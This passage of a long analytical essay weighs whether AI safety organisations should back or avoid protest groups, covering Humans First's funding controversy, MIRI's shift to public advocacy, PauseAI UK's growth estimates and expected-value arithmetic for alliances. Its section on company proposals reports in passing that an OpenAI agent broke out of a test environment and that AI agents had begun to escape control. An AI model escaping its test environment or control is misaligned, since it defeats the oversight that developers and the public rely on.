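| The group concealed this | The Dossier | Partly true. Its website left out the founders, but an organiser confirmed the centre's role to NBC News in March |
| Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Coefficient Giving, pays for it | The Dossier | Unproven. Coefficient Giving had given the centre over $10.5 million by early 2024, but Kremer denies taking his money |
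| It is a left-wing group pretending to be conservative | The Daily Wire and Curtis | Wrong about the group since April, whose leaders are Trump loyalists |
| Its photographs show AI-generated protesters | Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory | Apparently false |
| It has no real grassroots | The Dossier | False at least in Kenilworth, where residents were already campaigning |

Kremer's denial is incomplete. She told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to the centre for several years, and that Humans First had become independent before she joined. But the centre's staff had incorporated Humans First only that January, about when she was joining. In August she told Transformer that the group still hadn't repaid the centre's loan, and she wouldn't say how much it was. Humans First didn't answer when Transformer asked about other funders, and there seems to be no public record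 of a repayment since then.

The accusation that Humans First was only pretending to be conservative relied partly on old information. The Daily Wire used an NBC report from March, when the group still had a left wing. After April, Humans First hired six advisers and staff, many of them from Trump's political movement. One had signed a false certificate stating that Trump won Georgia in 2020. The Lexington Institute's writer saw no evidence that the group was conservative, partly because one demonstrator chanted against "GOP data centers" and another wore a Democratic candidate's T-shirt. But this is evidence about the demonstrators rather than the organisation, and many of them would have opposed the local data centre whoever organised the protest.

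In Kenilworth, too, Renee Spaziani and her neighbours were already opposing a data centre at council meetings when she saw a Facebook advertisement for the July protests, though Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for any such advertisement. The protesters included Democrats, Republicans and people tired of both parties, and few knew more about Humans First than its name. Spaziani learned of Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist on the day of the protest. Some progressives had already emailed her, worried about what the group stood for. Leicht had predicted that a sponsor would taint spontaneous protest, and here residents faced concerns about a sponsor they knew almost nothing about.

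People on the left were also suspicious of the group. Spitfire News contrasted the group's claim to be nonpartisan with the many Trump supporters on its social media pages. Within weeks, the group had stopped trying to be neutral.

The accusation of astroturfing has since spread to protests with no known link to Humans First. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) attacked September's marches outside OpenAI and Anthropic. T-shirts and robots show that somebody planned a march, but nearly every march is planned. A charge of astroturfing needs evidence of a hidden sponsor, and Humans First has made the charge easier to believe even about groups that have no such sponsor.

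### Avoiding what happened to climate policy

The centre wanted a conservative organiser because Republicans then held the White House and both houses of Congress, and Republican voters were nearly as worried about AI as Democrats. Transformer cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails.

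The parties differ more over data centres. Polls by Pew, Gallup, Ipsos and Marquette Law School in 2026 suggest that Democrats are about 10 to 20 percentage points more opposed, depending on the question. But Republicans don't favour them either. KSL's *Data center protests go national as backlash grows* cites a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which only 14% of Americans would support a data centre in their community for large technology companies' AI projects. Humans First thus moved from a subject on which the two parties' voters agreed to one on which they agree somewhat less, but which more of them were ready to protest about.

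Some safety advocates fear that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did in America. In 2008 both presidential candidates supported a cap on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. A bill to create one passed the House the next year with only eight Republican votes and died in the Senate. The Tea Party helped to make opposition to such laws a test of Republican loyalty. Once a position on an issue becomes a sign of party membership, voters take their view from their leaders, and a legislator who compromises risks losing the next primary.

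One response is to concentrate on Republicans, on the theory that Democrats need less persuading. One objection is that nationalists may want AI companies restrained at home but still reject an agreement with China, and a pause would be hard to sustain without one. An "America First AI policy" could include pre-release testing, but it fits awkwardly with international inspectors in American data centres.

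The autumn campaign showed signs of both agreement and division between the parties. In Ohio, according to WNYC's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026), the Democratic candidate for governor proposed a conditional moratorium, and the Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, wanted data centre companies to pay nearby residents' power bills. The two were competing to be tougher on the industry, the opposite of what their parties did on climate. But Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) described a new Democratic super PAC spending $4 million to attack four House Republicans for siding with the AI industry. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) adds that 75% of the data centres under construction are in mainly Republican states. That could lead Republicans to respond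 to angry residents or to defend the industry as a local employer. If Democrats keep using the issue against them while Trump defends data centres, more Republicans may conclude that opposing the industry is a Democratic cause.

Humans in Control (2026), founded in the same month as Humans First, is one of several attempts to work across this divide, and it is still a single cross-party organisation. It recruits volunteers in the states that vote early in presidential primaries, where they can question candidates from both parties. Its eventual aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. Its announcement listed ways it might fail, including losing trust across party lines and attracting volunteers who campaign for policies that don't reduce severe risks. Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, has been its director since August. His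 experience is valuable, but critics of Humans First cited one organiser's years in the climate movement as evidence of a left-wing plot, and they could use Warnow's record the same way. The group acknowledged that it needed a more politically diverse team.

Separate left and right groups let each side speak to its own supporters without apologising for the other, but the sponsor has to sustain both. Humans First's conservative half hired staff and held a national protest while the progressive half was still looking for a director, so the centre's loan had in effect launched a conservative group. Brad Carson's campaign group, Public First Action, was more open. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the group announced in its own name how much it would spend on winning over Republicans, so opponents can still object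 to the campaign but can't claim to have exposed its sponsor.

In Kenilworth, Spaziani stayed strictly neutral on everything except one demand. That approach suits a borough council deciding about one building. In Congress, where parties control the agenda, a neutral group still needs sponsors from one or both parties. The group also can't control the politics of a national organisation that lends its name to the event.

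A joint text is less demanding than any of these. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute helped bring about, carries the logos of the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, alongside PauseAI's. None of these groups had to merge or trust another's leaders. The Dossier attacked the declaration too, as the work of effective altruists, but a union federation with millions of members is hard to dismiss as somebody's invention. For a safety organisation that wants support from both parties, getting established groups to sign one text looks safer than creating a new group, though it produces fewer protesters.

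### What a funder should disclose and control

American law lets most advocacy non-profits keep their donors' names from the public, so disclosure is usually the funder's choice. At a minimum, a new group's website should name its founders and give the amount of the first grant or loan and any conditions attached. The founders' names will probably come out anyway. Zhang and Agarwal's were on the incorporation papers, and a hostile writer published them within about two months.

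Disclosure wouldn't have stopped Sacks from attacking Humans First, and critics could have used the centre's role against the group from the first day. But Schachtel's most damaging evidence was what the website left out. If the centre had announced its role at the launch, nobody would have been surprised to read that a safety organisation had started a campaign about AI safety.

Local partners should also hear about the funding before they agree to share an event. If Spaziani had known, she might well have gone ahead, since she cared about little besides one data centre. But she could have decided for herself and had an answer ready when the journalists asked.

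Partial disclosure invites the same suspicion. When Sapiens First sought $750,000, it published a detailed budget, including $55,000 for an organiser in Sacramento. It also said that researchers from AI safety non-profits were advising it informally, but that it would name them only on request. The advisers may have good reasons for privacy, but an opponent would quote that statement before the budget. Humans in Control has published a gift policy under which it accepts money from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives.

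Deciding how much to control the group is harder than deciding what to disclose. If a funder approves every slogan, the charge of astroturfing is true, but if it imposes no conditions, it may end up paying for a campaign it doesn't believe in. A reasonable compromise is to set rules of conduct, such as no violence and no knowingly false claims, and let the group choose its own demands. The funder could also state in advance what would end its support, including a change in the group's party alignment or main subject. It should publish these terms and be wary of any that it would be embarrassed to make public.

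A loan is an awkward way to fund a protest group. It lets the group claim that it doesn't depend on a donor, but a group that can't repay still depends on its lender, and the lender can't easily write off the debt. A grant with a fixed end date would be simpler to explain and would show sooner whether the group can raise money from its own supporters.

Some of what happened to Humans First was unusual. Few organisers have a past as notorious as Kremer's, and few new groups attract the attention of a White House adviser in their first weeks. Other funders are much more likely to face the problems of hiring a leader who already has a following. Such a leader can fill a protest in a month, but the followers are loyal to the leader and will leave if the leader does. The sponsor also remains associated with the leader's record after political power changes hands. The centre backed Kremer when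 Republicans controlled Congress, but Democrats whose votes it needs later may hold her part in the January 6 rally against it.

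## What are the reasons for staying away, and what does staying away cost?

The Center for AI Safety could have avoided the trouble over Humans First by staying away from protest. Most safety organisations do stay away, many without having discussed it. But abstention is also a policy, and its effects depend partly on the form it takes.

### Forms of abstention

An organisation can say nothing about protest groups, leave the work to others who are better at it, wait until it knows more, or publicly distance itself. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each. These are guesses, because nobody seems to have asked either audience.

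| Form | What protesters may conclude | What officials may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The organisation doesn't care, or is protecting its ties with AI companies | Usually nothing, unless they are already looking for a link |
| Leaving it to others | It wishes them well but won't take risks for them | It has a different job, though it may sympathise |
| Waiting | It will turn up once the movement is winning | It is undecided, and they may be able to influence it |
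| Public distancing | It has taken the other side | It disapproves of the group, and may once have been close to it |

An organisation can leave protest to others and stay friendly with them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it would not invest in protests or grass-roots campaigns because they didn't play to its strengths. It added that it was glad others were making progress with them, and that some of its staff attended protests as individuals. This gave protesters little reason to take offence, and would show officials who read it that MIRI was a different kind of organisation from the protest groups.

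This form of abstention works only if somebody else does the outreach. The British campaign against the slave trade, which Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK likes to cite, combined lobbying in Parliament with a growing popular movement. If every lobbyist had left public outreach to somebody else, there might have been no movement. Even with both, as Transformer notes, Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, 20 years after the main abolition committee was founded.

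Leicht recommends public distancing to funders, saying they should "disassociate with movement-building efforts very clearly". But a funder that has never paid for a protest has little to gain from an announcement, which would offend protesters and make officials wonder what prompted it. Distancing makes more sense when a link is already public, as John Sherman's job at the Center for AI Safety was. Public distancing also commits an organisation to less than it may seem to. The centre disowned a remark by Sherman in 2025, and its staff incorporated a protest group the following January.

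### Staff, access and secrecy

An organisation might lack the people to run a protest, even if the protest could never embarrass it or change its message. At the start of 2024, MIRI had a communications team of two, one of whom had done most of the work alone for a decade. It wanted to hire people who wrote very well, argued validly and shared its outlook, but found few who did all three. Organising a crowd takes different skills, such as dealing with police and stewards. Staff may also lack the temperament for it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that her protests stay small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

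US law also bars charities from supporting candidates for office and limits how much they can lobby, so a charity that joins a campaign to pass a bill or unseat a senator has to watch what its partners do in its name. MIRI gave its charitable status as one reason for leaving some policy work to organisations with a different legal form.

The trust of companies and governments is harder to replace than staff time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such trust makes possible. METR's researchers saw internal evidence of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, evidence that no protester or legislator could have demanded. They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could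 only tell readers where a conclusion depended on redacted evidence.

Such access may soon become more valuable. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. They would report incidents and have access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. A technical group that hopes for one of those places has a reason to avoid anything that might make a company hesitate to choose it, including links to protesters, although no company is known to have punished a group for such links.

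Another reason some early researchers avoided the public was that talking about very powerful AI might encourage people to build it. According to Transformer, this fear was partly borne out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned of extinction, but it also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. The argument for secrecy is much weaker now that several companies are openly racing to build it.

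### Will the movement grow anyway?

Alignment organisations lose little by staying away if the protests will grow to the same size without their help. Leicht thinks AI safety is unlikely to be short of general political support. The data-centre campaigns support this view, since they spread to nearly every American state without safety organisations planning it.

Miller expects growth for a more general reason. *One year of PauseAI UK* treats public concern as a bell curve, in which each person starts to worry once AI reaches a certain level of capability. A few people worry early, a few never will, and most have thresholds in between. As AI improves steadily, the number of worried people rises slowly at first and then very fast. Miller uses the model to argue for building a movement now, but an abstainer could also use it, because the people in the middle of the curve will start to worry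 whether or not a campaign reaches them.

Worried people still need someone to organise protests. When Miller wrote, PauseAI UK had confirmed funding only until the end of June 2026. It was still marching in November, so it evidently found a way to carry on, but a small group that depends on one source of money can easily close just before the public becomes interested. The larger doubt is about what kind of movement will grow. Without safety organisations, it will probably grow around electricity bills, which weakens the case for staying away for any organisation that needs protesters to ask for something else.

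### The option value of waiting

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open while more information comes in. It matters here because an alliance is easier to start than to end. An organisation that waits can still join next year, but if it joins now and later leaves, its name will remain on leaflets already handed out.

Suppose a group has a 60% chance of being a good partner and a 40% chance of being a bad one. A joint campaign with a good partner would gain a safety organisation 10 points, and one with a bad partner would lose it 20. Joining now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2 points, which is worse than never joining. If six months of watching would reveal which kind of group it is, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 30%, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 7, or 4.2 points.

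In general, waiting beats joining now if

(chance of a bad partner × loss from one) > (chance of a good partner × gain from one × share of the gain lost by waiting)

In the example, 8 is greater than 1.8, so the organisation should wait. But suppose it would lose only 5 points by leaving a bad partner, instead of 20, and waiting would remove half of the benefit. The left side would then be 2 and the right side 3, so it should join at once. Option value is therefore a good argument against signing a joint demand or founding a group, but a poor one against a private conversation, which is easy to end.

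The calculation also depends on the organisation learning something while it waits. If it ignores protest groups for six months, it will know no more at the end and will have lost part of the benefit.

The AI safety field has already tried a version of this in its policy work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that many safety advocates, including his company, Anthropic, had so far asked mainly for measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports. These would let governments see what was coming and react quickly. He thought little else had been possible, but that such measures were "not enough" now that AI was improving much faster than legislatures could act. The same applies to alliances, because an organisation that expects the important decisions within a year cannot use information that arrives in two.

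### What the inside route has achieved

Abstention mainly protects an organisation's ability to work from inside governments and AI companies, so it is worth more if inside work is effective. Inside work was most successful in 2023 and 2024, when it helped produce President Biden's executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. The institute hired skilled people from the leading companies, and other governments set up similar institutes. Within the companies, researchers secured a substantial share of computing power for alignment work.

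Trump has since cancelled the order and the EU has moved to weaken its Act. The British institute survives, but it relies on companies' cooperation, which Google DeepMind withheld before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Laws in the American states have lasted better so far. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that California state senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, failed, but his later bill, SB 53, passed in 2025. On this record, insiders should prefer a modest law to an ambitious executive order, because a president can cancel an order at will, while a statute or an institute with its own staff takes more effort to remove.

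In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to ask for limits themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body able to slow the most advanced development. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the text of a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. Its signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier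 Essay* (2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing the frontier in general.

OpenAI made the most specific proposal. On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI said it had suspended work on its strongest models in September, when one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment.

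OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

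Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But Kaplan also saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore presumably stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

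The proposals are still far from being rules. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

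Insiders and protesters can both claim some credit for the change. Safety researchers have worked with companies for years on ideas like tying a company's progress to its safeguards. But in March 2026 protesters outside Anthropic's office were demanding that chief executives promise to pause if their competitors did, which is close to a system of shared limits. More than a thousand employees of AI companies also called for a possible slowdown, and AI agents had begun to escape control. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

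The proposals do strengthen the case for abstention for some organisations. If companies adopt limits, they will need outsiders to design better measures than perplexity and to check the results, and METR is better qualified for that work than for protest. But the penalties missing from the proposals would probably have to come from a law, which would need votes to pass.

### What staying away costs

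The best-known drawback of staying away is that whoever turns up will shape the laws, as Alexander McCoy warns. Celia Ford adds that safety researchers have tended to work out of sight, and that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals have filled the gap. But an organisation can narrow that gap without engaging with protests. In February 2026 Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI met Senator Bernie Sanders at their Berkeley office. The next month Sanders announced his moratorium bill, which includes a safety review of AI products. The meeting may have had no effect on the bill's text, since Sanders was presumably interested already. Still, talking to the politician who writes the demand could be an easier way to influence it than talking to the protesters who support him.

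Trust may also be harder to win later. Organisers remember who came to their small early meetings, and an institute that introduces itself only after the movement has gained political power will look as if it wants to use that power. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, observed that outsiders already find it hard to know how far to trust the AI safety field's stated motives, because acting on them tends to look the same as seeking power. However, unions and churches signed the Future of Life Institute's declaration without years of shared meetings, and a large movement that urgently needs an expert may accept one it has not worked with before.

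Protesters may also take silence as support for the companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the field's position to a world in which people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complains that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as "good guys", though all of them are in the same race. Critics also worry about "safetywashing", in which a company uses its safety researchers' work to look responsible while carrying on as before. METR's redacted assessment states its limits openly, but a suspicious reader could still conclude that the company being assessed decides what METR may publish.

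Some insiders have come to share these doubts. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". One resignation doesn't show that working inside the companies has failed, since most of Coxon's colleagues stayed, but it makes it harder for those who stay away from the protests to say nothing about the companies.

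This last drawback is the easiest to avoid, because an organisation can stay away from protests and still criticise companies in public. Organisations that depend on access to those companies will find public criticism hardest, and they also have the best reasons to abstain from protests.

### Why MIRI went public

MIRI had avoided the general public for longer than almost anyone. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment. It spent most of the next two decades doing research and talking to technical people who might join in.

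MIRI changed its mind for two reasons. First, the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", as Soares wrote in December 2020, and the strength of GPT-4 in 2023 suggested that less time was left than some of its staff had thought. Second, people outside the field responded better than MIRI had expected. When Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs in *Time* magazine that year, the article was the site's most visited page for a week, and many readers with no technical background reacted sensibly. At a Senate forum on AI, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their estimate of the chance of doom. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports less hope of solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hope of an agreement between governments to stop.

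MIRI thought its new plan, policy work, was very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was best at research and that influencing decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more within three years than hoping for regulation. Those three years are nearly over, and some evidence supports the staff member's view. Congress has passed no general law on the most powerful models, while the heads of two leading companies are asking for limits. However, they are asking after a year of public alarm, to which MIRI contributed.

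MIRI's new approach was blunt. Its communications manager had often heard that MIRI should be more diplomatic and save up its credibility. MIRI decided that enough organisations were already doing that, some with staff who privately agreed with MIRI, and accepted that officials might stop inviting it for a while.

MIRI seems to have lost few invitations. MIRI (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, and that members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. MIRI also took part in the working groups for the EU's code of practice on AI, its chief executive testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and one of its researchers addressed a United Nations scientific board. This account comes from an appeal for donations, which would naturally omit any officials who stopped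 replying. The appeal raised just over $1.8 million from donors, well short of its target even with a matching grant of $1.6 million.

MIRI moved towards protest more slowly. In 2024 it thought protest didn't suit it and left protests to others. In March 2026 its president, Soares, spoke at one, and *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) lists him as a speaker for the much larger march planned for July. Trazzi quoted a description of the expected crowd as half AI safety people and half "random anti-data-center-type groups". MIRI was therefore providing a speaker for a mixed coalition without having to organise anything.

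Other abstainers should copy MIRI only if they share its reasons. A group that still expects alignment research to succeed in time has much more to lose by moving its staff to publicity. MIRI also needed the companies' goodwill less than METR does, because most of its work was theoretical and required no access to their models.

### Leicht's middle course

Leicht still wants safety organisations to have some public support. Leicht prefers that it come from narrow groups, such as workers campaigning on automation or artists campaigning on copyright. These groups would provide political strength in different fights, and a scandal in one would do little harm to a policy institute.

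An institute can reduce some of the disadvantages of staying away by supporting a youth group's bill for a few months. It gains allies and some experience of working with campaigners, and the commitment ends when the bill passes or fails. The institute can also show that it will oppose AI companies on at least one issue.

Other problems would shift rather than disappear. Somebody has to start and fund these groups, and if safety funders do it, opponents can make the same charge of astroturfing that Leicht warns about. If the groups form on their own, they will choose their own issues. Artists will ask for payment and workers for job protection, and neither demand has much effect on severe risks. No existing constituency focuses on extinction, so that issue would still need its own group, which would look very much like PauseAI.

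Leicht's main example, the youth organisation Encode, has outgrown the model. By April 2026 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was commenting on OpenAI's plans for superintelligence in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026). Calvin called the company's ideas on audits and incident reporting good, and in the same interview criticised its executives' part in Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network. A narrow group can evidently earn enough standing to speak about the most powerful models, and can praise a company while also criticising it. But in doing so it becomes recognisable as an AI safety organisation and loses some of the distance that made it a safe partner.

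## How can an organisation decide between outreach and abstention?

The choice between outreach and abstention depends on both the organisation and the protest group. The procedure below draws on the cases already described. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole, but it requires an organisation to write down its reasons before becoming attached to a partner.

### The procedure

1. State the aim. Write one sentence describing what should be different in a year if the outreach works, such as "the state senate passes a law on incident reporting". "Build relationships with the movement" is too vague, because no result could show that it had failed. Ask too whether a union or a meeting with a legislator would achieve the same thing at less risk.
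2. Scout, more thoroughly if the plan is to go far up the ladder of options.
3. Check whether anything rules the group out. Its leaders may encourage or excuse violence, it may knowingly deceive the public or its partners, or its main demand may be likely to raise severe risks.
4. Compare the rungs that remain. For each, estimate the gain from a good partner, the loss from a bad one, and the cost of doing nothing.
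5. Choose the lowest rung that yields most of the gain.
6. Set a review date and the terms for leaving, and tell the partner both.

The conditions in step 3 come before any estimates because someone keen on a partnership can always imagine a gain large enough to outweigh a threat of violence. The conditions need narrow definitions, or no group would pass. A large group can't vouch for every member, so the test for violence is how its leaders respond to it. Stop AI's leaders reported their colleague to the police, which counts in their favour. A false claim becomes deception when the group repeats it after seeing the correct figures. A demand should rule a group out only if it would probably raise severe risks, since almost any rule about AI could do so in some imaginable future.

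Ruling a group out means giving it no help, money or shared platform. An organisation can still watch the group, and should tell the police if it learns of a threat.

For a new group, the review should come within about three months, which is how long Humans First took to change its politics. Reasonable grounds for leaving include a new main demand, a change of leader, and a refusal to correct a joint leaflet. A partner that knows these terms from the start has less reason to feel betrayed if the organisation leaves.

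### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An organisation is thinking of signing a joint demand with a protest group. Signing would be worth +10 if the group is suitable and −15 if it isn't. The chance that it is suitable is 0.55, and abstention is worth 0. Signing without scouting is then worth

0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 15 = −1.25

so the organisation should abstain.

Now suppose that scouting gives the right answer 80% of the time. Out of 100 such groups, 55 would be suitable, and scouting would approve 44 of them. It would also wrongly approve 9 of the 45 unsuitable ones. If the organisation signs only after a good report, the plan is worth

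0.44 × 10 − 0.09 × 15 = 3.05

Scouting therefore pays if it costs less than 3.05.

The answer changes if staying away does harm. Suppose abstaining is worth −2, perhaps because a bill is about to pass without the organisation's input. Signing blind, at −1.25, is now better than abstaining. The scouted plan leads to abstention in 47 cases out of 100, so it is worth 3.05 − 0.47 × 2, or 2.11, which is 3.36 more than signing blind. The pressure to act makes scouting slightly more valuable here, because the alternative is now to join a group that has a 45% chance of being unsuitable. With these numbers, scouting is most valuable when abstaining is worth −1.25, the same as signing blind. It becomes worthless only when abstaining is worth less than about −9, because the organisation would then sign even after a bad report.

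The example also shows that a small change in assumptions can reverse the decision. If abstention carries no loss, signing without vetting the group breaks even when the chance that the group is suitable is 60%. If abstention carries a loss of 2, the break-even chance falls to 52%. Hardly anyone can estimate such a chance to within eight percentage points, so two sensible directors could disagree about the same group.

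Comparing the options helps more than refining the estimate. The table adds two options that take fewer resources, also with invented values. After a favourable report, the chance that the group is suitable rises to 44 in 53, or 83%.

| Option | Value with a suitable group | Value with an unsuitable group | Expected value without scouting | Expected value after a good report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
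| Private contact | +3 | −1 | 1.20 | 2.32 |
| Supplying facts | +7 | −3 | 2.50 | 5.30 |
| Joint demand | +10 | −15 | −1.25 | 5.75 |

Private contact and supplying facts are worth doing even without much scouting. After a good report, the joint demand has the highest expected value, but supplying facts yields 92% of that value while risking a fifth of the loss. If the loss from a bad partner were 18 instead of 15, supplying facts would have the higher expected value. This is the reason to choose the lowest rung that yields most of the gain. The organisation can move to a higher rung once it knows the group better.

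The arithmetic doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. If a partner's violence could mean a loss of 50, even the scouted plan would lose slightly on average. The arithmetic also assumes that suitability is fixed, although a group that passes in March may have a new leader by June. And it counts only this organisation's gains and losses, although a scandal could harm others that had no say in the decision.

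### PauseAI UK's million marchers

Real estimates of this kind are rare, but there is one for PauseAI UK's plans. *One year of PauseAI UK*, published in June 2026, described two ways the group could succeed. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby members of parliament as relentlessly as the American sugar industry lobbies Congress. In the other, the group becomes a mass movement. Its protests keep doubling every seven months until a serious but survivable AI disaster frightens millions of people. A million of them march in Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause.

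A commenter who hoped the group would get its funding put the mass-movement scenario at roughly 0.5%:

0.5 (protests keep doubling) × 0.1 (a big enough disaster happens) × 0.1 (the government acts on the protest) = 0.005

The scenario needed a march of a million people. At the claimed rate of growth, a march would draw about 10,000 by early 2029, around when some forecasters expected AI to outperform top human experts. A "big enough" disaster therefore meant one that multiplied turnout by about 100.

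The probabilities can be multiplied even if the events are linked, as long as each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, objected that the disaster and the government's response were linked, and thought a government fairly likely to act after such a shock. Miller also put the chance of the disaster at 0.3. If the chance that the government then acts were 0.5, a figure Miller didn't give, these two changes would raise the product to 7.5%, which is 15 times the commenter's estimate and high enough to be a reasonable bet.

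The commenter, counting only people who had come to ask for a pause, found turnouts of about 20, 20, 40 and 150 between November 2023 and February 2026, which is a doubling roughly every nine months. Mills's figure of about 1,000 for the November 2026 march would mean that turnout had doubled every three months or so since February. If the true figure was in the low hundreds, growth stayed much closer to the earlier rate. Miller has said that turnout depends heavily on how much work goes into a protest, so the past rate is a poor guide to what would happen if the organisers ran out of money.

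A small version of such a shock occurred in September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported a protest at Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher's warning. Miller, whose first protest in 2023 consisted of two people, told Foot that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Despite the surge in sign-ups, November's crowd was at most about seven times as large as PauseAI's share of February's. A hundredfold jump would need a much worse event. The events of September also suggest that growth and warnings are linked, since alarming news brings in recruits.

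The government responded, but only in words. On the day of the protest, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, said that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" and were ready to work with other countries. Three days earlier, IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) had reported that more than 70 parliamentarians were pressing Burnham to support international safeguards on superintelligence. This happened without a large march. A government may therefore be more likely to act after a shock than the commenter assumed, but protesters would deserve less of the credit. A funder deciding whether to pay for protests needs to know how much the protests add. The commenter noted that the estimate left this out, along with how much influence Britain would have over a treaty.

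The 0.5% also covers only one way the group could succeed. Miller gave the lobbying scenario about a 20% chance of happening before AI transforms society, or 50% if the group had ten staff. Those are generous figures from the head of a group that then had about 20 volunteers regularly helping behind the scenes. Still, an organisation that estimates the odds of only one scenario will underrate a group that could succeed in several ways.

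### When one organisation decides for the rest

Any safety organisation can found a protest group without asking the others, but all of them may suffer if it goes wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why such plans go ahead too often, even when everyone involved means well.

Suppose that a plan would do more harm than good, and that ten organisations with the same goals each judge it separately. Their estimates will vary. Nine may see that the plan is bad, but if one overestimates the benefits enough, it acts and the others live with the result. The most optimistic estimate decides, however accurate the average is. If each organisation has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful plan for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* organisations goes ahead is

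1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, *p* is about 16%, so the chance that at least one organisation makes a mistake is about 50% with four organisations and would be 82% with ten. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a post about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, describes ten more reliable organisations that each judge correctly 90% of the time. All ten avoid the mistake only 35% of the time, but this rises to 74% if checks by colleagues and outsiders cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%.

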